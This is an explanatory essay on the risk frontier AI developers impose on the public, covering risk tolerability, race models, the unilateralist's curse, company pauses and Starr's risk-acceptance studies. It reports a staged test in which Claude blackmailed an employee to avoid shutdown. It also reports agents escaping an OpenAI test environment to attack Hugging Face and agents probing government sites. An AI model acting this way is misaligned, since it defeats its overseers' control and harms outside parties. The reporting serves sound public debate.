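# The risk that frontier AI developers impose on the public, and the case for risk-based controls

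## What does it mean to say that AI developers impose a risk on the public?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models, and the leaders of each company decide whether to train the next one and whether to release it. Customers then decide whether to use it. If the model helps someone build a weapon, or acts in ways its developer cannot stop, many of the people harmed, who were never asked whether they accepted the risk, may never have used the model and may live in a country where the company has no office.

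Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, made that complaint in September 2026 in a post on X that accused the frontier companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares releasing an AI model to a taxi driver's choice at a canal bridge that is starting to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would refuse. When Häggström wrote, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Häggström thought the decision put the lives of all eight billion people at risk, but Altman, unlike the driver, had asked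 few or none of them. Häggström concedes that nobody knows the probability in the AI case, and that a useful model does far more good than saving five minutes. He thinks that the differences between the cases, taken together, call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. This is doubtful for the difference in benefits, since a larger benefit ordinarily excuses a larger risk. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but this is weak evidence about the odds, since a jump with a 1% chance of disaster would usually succeed too.

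### The terms

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their definition includes models that could pose such risks, not just those known to, because many of the precautions they propose come before anyone knows what a new model can do. They left out narrow systems, such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules, and admitted that their wording was too loose for a statute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also covers the agents that people build on top of such models, and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power because the most capable models keep changing. Legislators need a more precise definition, so they identify a frontier developer, meaning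 a company that trains such models, by the computation it uses in training, its revenue, or both.

Much of the vocabulary of risk comes from older industries. A standard source is *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of industrial safety. It uses "risk" to mean the chance of an adverse event taken together with its consequences, so an estimate has to name the event, its likelihood and its severity. People blur these in ordinary speech, for example by calling a steeplechaser's jump at a high fence risky because a fall would be nasty, even where a fall is unlikely. Similarly, two people can agree that frontier AI is "risky" but disagree about which harms it might cause, how likely they are or how severe they would be.

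"Catastrophic risk", the chance of harm on a very large scale, also has no agreed threshold of severity. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, told their panel of experts to consider more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in damage. Other writers use the term only for human extinction.

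An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the decision or transaction that causes it. For example, a factory's neighbours breathe its smoke even though they have no part in its sales. An imposed risk is an externality in which one party's activity exposes other people to a possible harm they did not choose. The risk is imposed even if the harm never happens. A voluntary risk, such as a skier's, is one that a person chooses and could decline. HSE's example of an imposed risk is a dam, which endangers the people living near it while people further away share the benefit.

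HSE also distinguished between acceptable and tolerable risks. An acceptable risk is one that people will take "pretty well as it is". A tolerable risk is one they will live with for the sake of some benefit, provided that somebody controls it properly and keeps reducing it. British safety law requires the risk to be made "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Nuclear regulators define the boundaries of these categories numerically. One can therefore think that the risk from frontier AI is tolerable, and that work on frontier AI should continue for now, but that the risk is not acceptable.

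### The argument

With those terms the case against the developers fits into five lines, of which the last is the conclusion.

1. Training and releasing frontier AI carries a chance of catastrophic harm.
2. That harm would fall on people who did not choose the activity and cannot opt out of it.
3. Imposing such a risk needs a justification that private profit and private judgement do not supply.
4. Nobody has given one.
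5. So public authority should limit the risk.

The argument works only if the chance of harm is large enough to matter. Häggström points out that crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global disaster, through a chain of accidents like the one in Sarajevo in 1914, yet nobody has to justify crossing one to the world. The third line of the argument therefore depends on the size of the risk, even though the first line mentions no number.

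HSE gave a reason why private judgement is not enough long before anyone applied it to AI. When an activity shifts large benefits and costs between people, and those who bear the risk have not freely chosen it, the decision belongs to public discussion, representative institutions and the law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, seems to agree with much of this. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of CBS asked him who had elected him and Altman. He answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," as Fortune (2025) reported. He added that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that he wanted regulation. Some in Silicon Valley reply that he exaggerates the danger to help his company's reputation and sales, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

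The fourth line, that nobody has given a justification, depends on who has the burden of proof. Häggström puts it on developers, who he says should show before release that the risk is small. He thinks their present tests cannot show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation that will come up in use, and because a capable enough model might hide its abilities from the testers. The fourth line is much weaker if the burden is on the critics instead.

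The main critics each break the chain at a different place:

- **A chance of catastrophe.** Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any estimate a wild guess and puts doom well below nuclear holocaust in likelihood, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).
- **No way to opt out.** Few people deny this outright; the usual reply is that bystanders cannot opt out of the benefits either.
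- **The need for a special justification.** Defenders of technological progress can object that if this means everyone's consent, each person holds a veto over any large project, a difficulty that Häggström himself concedes.
- **No justification given.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, offers one: everyone now alive will die without a medical revolution, and AI far beyond human ability might bring it.
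- **The turn to public authority.** *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that society should build its safeguards at the frontier, but proposes private governance, and President Trump has encouraged the industry's "self-policing", as reported in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, had already answered the last of these objections in 2023. They called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough.

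### Who bears the risk

"The public" includes people in quite different positions. Users come closest to having chosen the risk, because they get something from the model and can stop using it. But stopping protects them only from harm caused by their own use, and they could still be hit by a cyberattack that somebody else's chatbot helped to write. Employees of the developers know more than anyone about the danger and are paid to work near it. They are also the first people exposed to a new model, since testing it means running it inside the company. Coxon could leave his job, but he would still be exposed to the risk.

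Bystanders get no such bargain, although they may gain from cheaper goods or better medicine. Foreign bystanders also have less say over the companies, because the leading ones are mostly American and the laws most likely to restrain them come from a legislature that people in Lagos or Jakarta cannot vote for.

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate from 1 to 5 how vulnerable various groups were to 24 kinds of AI risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with them. Median vulnerability ratings were 4 to 5 on nearly every risk for users and "affected stakeholders", which include the general public, and typically 3 to 4 for developers of general-purpose AI. For responsibility, the developers received 4 to 5 and the affected stakeholders 2 to 3. Economists call it moral hazard when those who decide on a risk do not bear all of the loss.

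The gap by itself proves little, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Airline passengers are also more vulnerable than the engineers responsible for them, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability hold the people responsible accountable for passengers' safety. The researchers judge that such mechanisms are barely begun or missing for AI. The moral hazard also depends on the type of catastrophe. It is weaker than it looks for human extinction, which would kill the executives and their children too, and stronger for a disaster that kills ten thousand strangers but leaves the company intact.

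Future people cannot choose whether to bear a risk, and counting them can greatly change its estimated size. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Using Bostrom's estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> humans might yet live on Earth instead raises the figure to ten billion. Häggström distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses, and thinks the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act.

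Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who already exist. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) could raise this to about 1,400 by ending the diseases of age. If launching it at once carries a chance *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400. If people could expect only 60 years, a gain of 20, the limit would be about 33%. The formula also compares launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, waiting a few years for safety work is often better. He leaves future generations for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper took them into account and found that even very long delays could be best if delay makes extinction less likely.

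### How the harm could come about

The plainest route is misuse, in which a model makes it easier for someone to do deliberate harm. In November 2025, according to CBS News, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by China had used its model Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies. Although a third party chooses the harm in such cases, the definition written by California's legislators covers any developer whose work "will materially contribute" to the damage, provided the risk was foreseeable. One might object that the hacker imposes the risk, and the developer no more than a maker of kitchen knives does. Misuse is also awkward to prevent. Logan Graham, who runs the team at Anthropic that looks for dangerous abilities, told CBS News that the skills a model needs for a biological weapon are usually those it needs for vaccines.

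In an accident, a model fails and causes harm that nobody intended. For example, if hundreds of hospitals rely on one model to check drug doses, it could make the same mistake in all of them on the same day.

Loss of human control, in which a model acts against what its operators want and they cannot readily stop it, is the route that worries Häggström and Russell most. It is also the hardest to illustrate from ordinary life. Anthropic's researchers staged a small version by giving Claude control of an email account at an invented company. From the messages, Claude could learn that it faced a shutdown and that the one employee able to prevent this was having an affair. It threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic says that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail, and that Claude stopped doing so after changes. The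 researchers had designed the test to leave the model few options, so it shows that such behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur. In 2026 AI systems also carried out real cyberattacks that nobody had authorised.

Other writers classify these risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability, and adds a category of systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. The routes to harm also overlap, because a system that escapes control may do damage using abilities that a criminal would also want.

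### What people say about the odds

At a conference in Washington in September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster. He said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). He did not define "badly" or give a probability of extinction, though people have often repeated his figure as a one-in-four chance of extinction. People also use "doom" to mean different things, including the death of every human being, the collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of control over society. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, gave a more specific estimate in September 2026, putting the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

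Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a long-standing critic of frontier AI companies, compares their work to Russian roulette. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that governments which let private companies play it with every human being were guilty of "a total dereliction of duty", according to Fortune (2026). He repeated the comparison to AP in December. One bullet in six chambers would make the risk about 17%, but Russell attached no such figure to the comparison. He objects that the companies are imposing the risk on others. Someone who plays Russian roulette alone takes a voluntary risk, but in his comparison the companies endanger everyone else as well as themselves. Bostrom rejects this comparison and prefers that of a heart patient weighing a dangerous operation against a disease that will otherwise kill him, though such a patient consents to the risk.

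None of these figures is a measurement. HSE could use records of past deaths to put a Briton's yearly chance of being killed by lightning at one in ten million. No such record exists for superintelligence, and estimates of the chance of doom range from LeCun's dismissal to the 99.99% given by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Amodei's 25% does show that the head of a frontier company thinks the chance of a very bad outcome is substantial, and he continues to build AI.

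## Does it matter that the developers are few?

Amodei is one of a handful of people who can make that choice. At the end of 2026, five American companies train models at or near the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, into which Elon Musk has folded his AI company xAI (Reuters, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claims first place for the latest on an index of coding ability, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This casts doubt on Alberto's view, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Anthropic and OpenAI alone dominate, judging by revenue and benchmark scores, and that the others will struggle to catch up.

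### Why there are so few

Many others want to join the few developers at the frontier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Most of them lack the money to train a frontier model, which takes many thousands of specialised chips, mostly designed by Nvidia, running together for months in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That covers all their building and equipment, not just AI training. A company without a cloud business has to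 raise the money elsewhere. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November, the largest on record, raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Experienced researchers are scarce too, and they mostly choose among the same few employers. A newer cause is that the best models now help to build their successors. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of this help. Companies that are behind can rent a rival's model, but the rival may withdraw it. OpenAI planned to cut off SpaceX's coding tool in November but then decided against it.

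Few companies develop frontier models, but many more people can control an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the trained model, so anyone with the hardware can run it, alter it and remove its safeguards. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He has an interest in the size of that gap, since he argues both for slowing down and for keeping advanced chips from China. If he is roughly right, a few companies control a new ability for about a year. After that, the number of people who can misuse it depends on what open-weight developers publish.

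### Who can stop a model

The chief executive normally decides when a model ships. The board can overrule or dismiss him, but this power has limits. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. OpenAI's board has since given a safety and security committee authority to delay a release. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and it set up a trust with no financial stake in the company to elect part of its board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so nobody inside the company can block him for long.

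Investors rarely have a say over a single model, and they usually stand to gain from its release. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

A model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it, so holding back a release doesn't remove the risk. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 95% of the agents were running an unreleased research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The decision that mattered was to run the model, and research staff make such decisions every day. OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system that can halt any of its research models within 35 seconds (reported in Russian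 in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*), but the company still decides when to use it.

### More developers, more chances of a mistake

Suppose six developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all six get it right is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%. So the chance that at least one releases its model is about 47%, compared with 10% for a single developer.

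*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. It shows that even if every agent wants only the common good, a group whose members each act on their own judgement will go ahead more often than is best, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. The problem therefore doesn't depend on greed or recklessness. The paper proposes that each agent give more weight to what the others think before acting alone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

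The 47% figure depends heavily on developers making their mistakes independently, and frontier developers are not independent. They read the same papers, hire each other's staff and use some of the same outside testers. Suppose half of each developer's 10% comes from a blind spot that all six share, and the rest from its own mistakes. The chance that at least one releases the dangerous model then falls to about 31%. If they always erred together, it would be 10%, however many developers there were. These lower figures are only partly reassuring, because when a shared test misses the danger, all six release the model at once and no cautious rival is left to raise the alarm.

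The result also depends on the number of decisions rather than the number of companies. A single developer that made six such decisions, each with an independent 10% chance of error, would face the same 47% chance of at least one error. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Halving the number of companies would do little to reduce the risk if the remaining ones released models twice as often.

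*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without general consent have mostly done good, and notes that the three philosophers concede that history does not support their principle. If inventors and dissidents had always waited for their peers to agree, the world might well be worse. This is a fair objection to applying the principle everywhere, but it is weaker for catastrophic risk, because any history we can study excludes mistakes that nobody survived.

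### The race model

In the unilateralist's curse, a developer's chance of error stays the same however many rivals it has. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman dropped that assumption in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), a model in which competition makes each team less careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

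Take the case where all the teams can see each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the next by Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and would then get about *s* − Δ. Staying behind gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e* (or 1, if that is smaller) before the runner-up is tempted to cut corners and pass it. If capabilities are spread evenly at random, the average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), so each extra team tends to shrink the lead and the safety that goes with it. With *e* = 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster, the model gives these chances of disaster:

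| Number of teams | Capability matters little (μ = 1) | Capability matters a lot (μ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% |
| 3 | 75% | 32% |
| 6 | 86% | 50% |

The percentages depend on the assumptions, but the direction of the effects is clear enough. Hostility between teams matters about as much as the number of teams. In the μ = 1 column, going from six teams to two cuts the risk by 19 percentage points, while halving the enmity between two teams cuts it by 25 points, to 42%.

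Extra teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability and cares very little who wins (*e* = 0.05, μ = 1), the risk is 31% with five teams and 37% with two. The winner of a larger field is likely to be more capable, and a more capable team can spare more for safety. But few people would say that today's rivals care so little who wins. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The same article describes a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a bigger advantage for the winner leaves less room for any agreement. So even two rivals can end up in a dangerous race if both think the winner gets everything.

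The older model is obviously too simple in some ways. It has one race, one winner and one decision about safety, and it treats a lone developer as perfectly safe because no rival is there to hurry it. In reality a lone developer can be careless or wrong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a more elaborate model with three companies. It takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a government cap on each company's risk lowers that to 40%. These figures are inputs to a scenario, not estimates. The paper's more useful result is that removing the contest for the prize, before the other motives, closes most of the gap between racing and coordinated companies in every case reported, including those that start from a 25% chance of catastrophe.

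There is little evidence from human participants. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a short, simplified race and found that those who fell behind took more unsafe options, and that an opponent's unsafe choices also influenced behaviour. These findings came from exploratory analysis, and the experiment did not test imposed risk, because the danger fell on the player who took it and not on bystanders. Still, if the pattern holds, the most worrying developer is the one in third or fourth place, and cutting the field from six to four would only put a different developer last.

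### Fewer to supervise, but harder to restrain

Having few developers makes regulation easier, because inspectors can work inside five companies much more easily than inside 500. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators in the companies with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors have. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) finds that neither has given the full access it promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

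On the other side, a few very large companies are hard for a government to restrain. About 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios, so a rule that hurt these companies would also hurt many voters' pensions. The companies also know more about the technology than officials do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and concludes that the few companies in that race should not police themselves, least of all the one that is winning. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, warns that the rules Amodei wants would burden newcomers most, an objection that comes up again with licensing.

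A small number of companies can also agree more easily, which would help if they agreed to be careful, but American competition law is an obstacle. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act forbids. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei has asked for a waiver that would let the companies discuss limits on pace. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Even if the companies are sincere, outsiders would struggle to tell an agreement to slow down for safety from one to slow down for profit.

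*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different answer to the race model, arguing that one careful company can lead the others to improve their safety practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. On this view, the founding of Anthropic added a competitor but lowered the total risk. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. It is hard to know which effect is larger, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic in it.

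### What rivalry has done to promises

The clearest evidence that competition erodes caution comes from Anthropic. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is close to what the race model predicts, since a team in that model gives up some of its lead to be safer. Nine of 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*.

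In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have now signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, applied the same reasoning to countries when he said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

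The letter describes pressure on companies not to slow down alone. That is a weaker claim than the common summary, repeated in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, that no company can. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the letter, wrote about willingness when he said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Amodei's September essay, which is also more careful than its reputation, says that limits on the pace of the industry require coordination, with government help where the law stands in the way, but it commits Anthropic to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone. Pachocki went further and wrote that he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns to become common, as quoted in Sloan (2026), *Pacing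 consensus*.

### The companies that did pause

In fact, companies slowed down on their own several times in 2026:

- Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably cost it a good part of a lead of several months.
- OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August. By OpenAI's own account, in *Path to Astra*, the pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models meant for release lasted two weeks, and its largest planned run waited until 28 August.
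- OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again in late September, after its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites, as Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported. The Insider gives a different trigger, a model in training that had reached an outside chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October, about a week later, with the models cut off from the internet.
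- Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic's delay was the only training pause that no incident had forced. Smaller research projects continued during it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), though the company also moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety and related work. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. But it still believes there was some delay, because the prospectus had already disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

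Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day regardless of the announcement.

So a frontier company can slow down alone, at least for weeks, and how much longer it could go on depends on its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But no company has a lead as long as the extra year or two that he had said in September would greatly reduce the risk.

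## Do people object more to imposed risks than to chosen ones?

The case against the frontier developers assumes that a risk needs more justification when the people who bear it did not choose it. Most people probably share that intuition, and in 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure it. His paper in *Science*, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, estimated that people accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater when they take them voluntarily, a figure still cited in arguments about new technology.

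### Starr's accident statistics

Starr looked up the risks that Americans already ran and what they got in return, rather than asking people for their opinions. He assumed that society had found an acceptable balance between the two by trial and error. Economists call this approach revealed preference because it means inferring what people want from what they do.

Starr measured risk in deaths per person-hour of exposure. If a million people each ski for ten hours in a winter and ten of them die, skiing has caused one death per million person-hours. This unit makes it possible to compare a sport that takes up a few weekends with a power grid that runs all year. Starr also used it to express his benchmark, the death rate from disease. If about one person in 100 dies of disease each year, disease causes roughly one death per million person-hours, since a year has 8,760 hours.

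He measured benefit in dollars per person per year. For a voluntary activity such as skiing, he used the average participant's spending, assuming that people pay about what a pastime is worth to them. For an involuntary activity, he estimated how much it added to the average person's income. He plotted risk against benefit, with one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones.

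The factor of 1,000 is the approximate gap between the two curves, with the involuntary one lower. On both curves, the accepted risk *R* seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit *B*, or *R* ∝ *B*<sup>3</sup>, so people would accept 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr found a similar pattern in mining, where accident rates rose with roughly the cube of the wage. He also noticed that as more Americans took up driving, its death rate fell until it was close to the rate for disease, and he thought people might judge other risks by comparing them with the risk of disease.

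Together, Starr's two main results are more favorable to developers than the factor of 1,000 alone suggests. He found that the risk people accept rises with the cube of the benefit, so an imposed activity would need only ten times the benefit of a chosen one for people to accept the same risk from it. Starr added that the benefits could be "real or imagined". If he was right, people will accept eight times the risk from a company that persuades them to expect twice the benefit, whether or not the benefit arrives.

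### Refitting the curves

Otway and Cohen (1975), working at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, repeated Starr's analysis with his data in *Revealed Preferences*. They had noticed that other writers were citing his results almost as laws of human behaviour and omitting his caveats.

Otway and Cohen first re-examined the figures for miners. Starr had treated the whole wage as the reward for danger, but a miner in a safe pit would still earn something. Otway and Cohen estimated basic pay in 1967 at about $2.00 an hour and subtracted it. The remainder rose roughly linearly with risk, and Starr's cubic relationship disappeared. Even the linear relationship may not reflect payment for danger, because larger coal mines generally paid more than small ones and had fewer accidents. Connolly and Mazur, whom Otway and Cohen cite, had already added other kinds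 of mining and more states in 1971, and saw no grounds for inferring any general relationship.

The curves for the wider set of activities changed as well:

| Data | Starr's exponent | Exponent after the re-examination | Extra risk accepted for twice the benefit, after the re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners' pay | 3 | about 1 | about 2 times |
| Voluntary activities | 3 | 1.8 | about 3.5 times |
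| Involuntary activities | 3 | about 6 | about 64 times |

The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so Starr placed that point arbitrarily along the benefit axis. Without it, three points remain, and moving any one changes the whole curve. Classing driving and flying as involuntary is also odd, since people choose to make a trip.

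With different exponents the two curves cross, so no single ratio can describe the gap between them. Suppose the ratio is 1,000 at some level of benefit. With exponents of 1.8 for chosen risks and 6 for imposed ones, it falls to about 54 when the benefit doubles and to about 3 when it doubles again. A little beyond five times the original benefit, the curves would imply that people accept more risk from imposed activities than from chosen ones, which is not credible either. Otway and Cohen thought the data too thin for any fitted curve and called the numerical ratio speculative, so they did not offer their exponents as better laws.

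Electricity shows how much the result depends on a single assumption. Starr valued it at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how much of the national product would vanish without it. Otway and Cohen instead used the electricity, gas and sanitation industries' contribution to the national product, which was about $100 per person. They did not claim that their number was the right one. But under the cube rule, a tenfold change in benefit means a thousandfold change in accepted risk, as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary activities.

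Rising incomes could explain the growth in car travel more simply than the disease yardstick does. While participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, Americans' disposable income roughly quadrupled after inflation. People may have bought cars because they could finally afford them, and not because the death rate had fallen to a level they found comfortable.

Otway and Cohen rejected the number, but they still thought that personal control and being able to avoid a risk matter a good deal to whether people accept it.

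### What past behaviour can reveal

Better data would not have fixed all of the method's problems. Accident records give the actual level of a risk, but people act on what they believe the risk to be, and they often have poor information. People who lived and worked among asbestos in the 1950s did not reveal a preference for it, since few of them knew what it did to the lungs. People also take risks for reasons that mortality tables don't record, such as prestige, and they put up with some risks because the alternative is worse or too expensive. A family may stay beside a smoky power station, for example, because they can't afford a house elsewhere.

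Revealed preference treats any risk people have tolerated as one they agreed to. By the same reasoning, a historian in 2050 could conclude that the public found the risk from frontier AI acceptable in 2026, because companies kept training models and billions of people went on with their lives. That conclusion would follow even if nobody outside the companies had a say.

### Asking people instead

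In the 1970s, a group of psychologists in Oregon asked people directly instead. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues recruited 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, for *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), which takes its title from Starr's question. The participants judged the risk and benefit of 30 activities and technologies, and the level of risk that would be acceptable for each. This psychometric method treats such judgements as measurements that researchers can average and correlate.

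The participants generally thought that current risks were too high, which is a problem for Starr's method because it assumes that current levels are roughly what people want. They also saw little systematic relation between an activity's current risk and its benefit. However, when they said what level would be acceptable, they allowed more risk for more beneficial activities. This supports Starr's claim that acceptable risk rises with benefit, but not his claim that it rises with the cube of the benefit. They also allowed more risk for voluntary activities, but they did the same for risks that were familiar, well understood or under the control of the person exposed.

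The 76 members of a civic club were not a representative sample of the American public. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein later compared League members with students, members of a business club and 15 experts on risk. League members ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous of the 30 items. The experts ranked it twentieth, and their rankings followed the annual number of deaths much more closely.

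In *Facts and Fears* (1980), the same three psychologists extended the list to 90 hazards and asked about 18 characteristics of each, such as whether its effects are immediate and whether it could kill many people at once. They then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds which characteristics rise and fall together. Slovic's *Perception of Risk*, published in *Science* in 1987, presented the result to a wider audience as a map of 81 hazards with two axes:

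- **Dread.** A hazard scores high if people feel that they cannot control it, and if it is frightening, potentially catastrophic, usually fatal, and unfair in who bears the risk and who gets the benefit.
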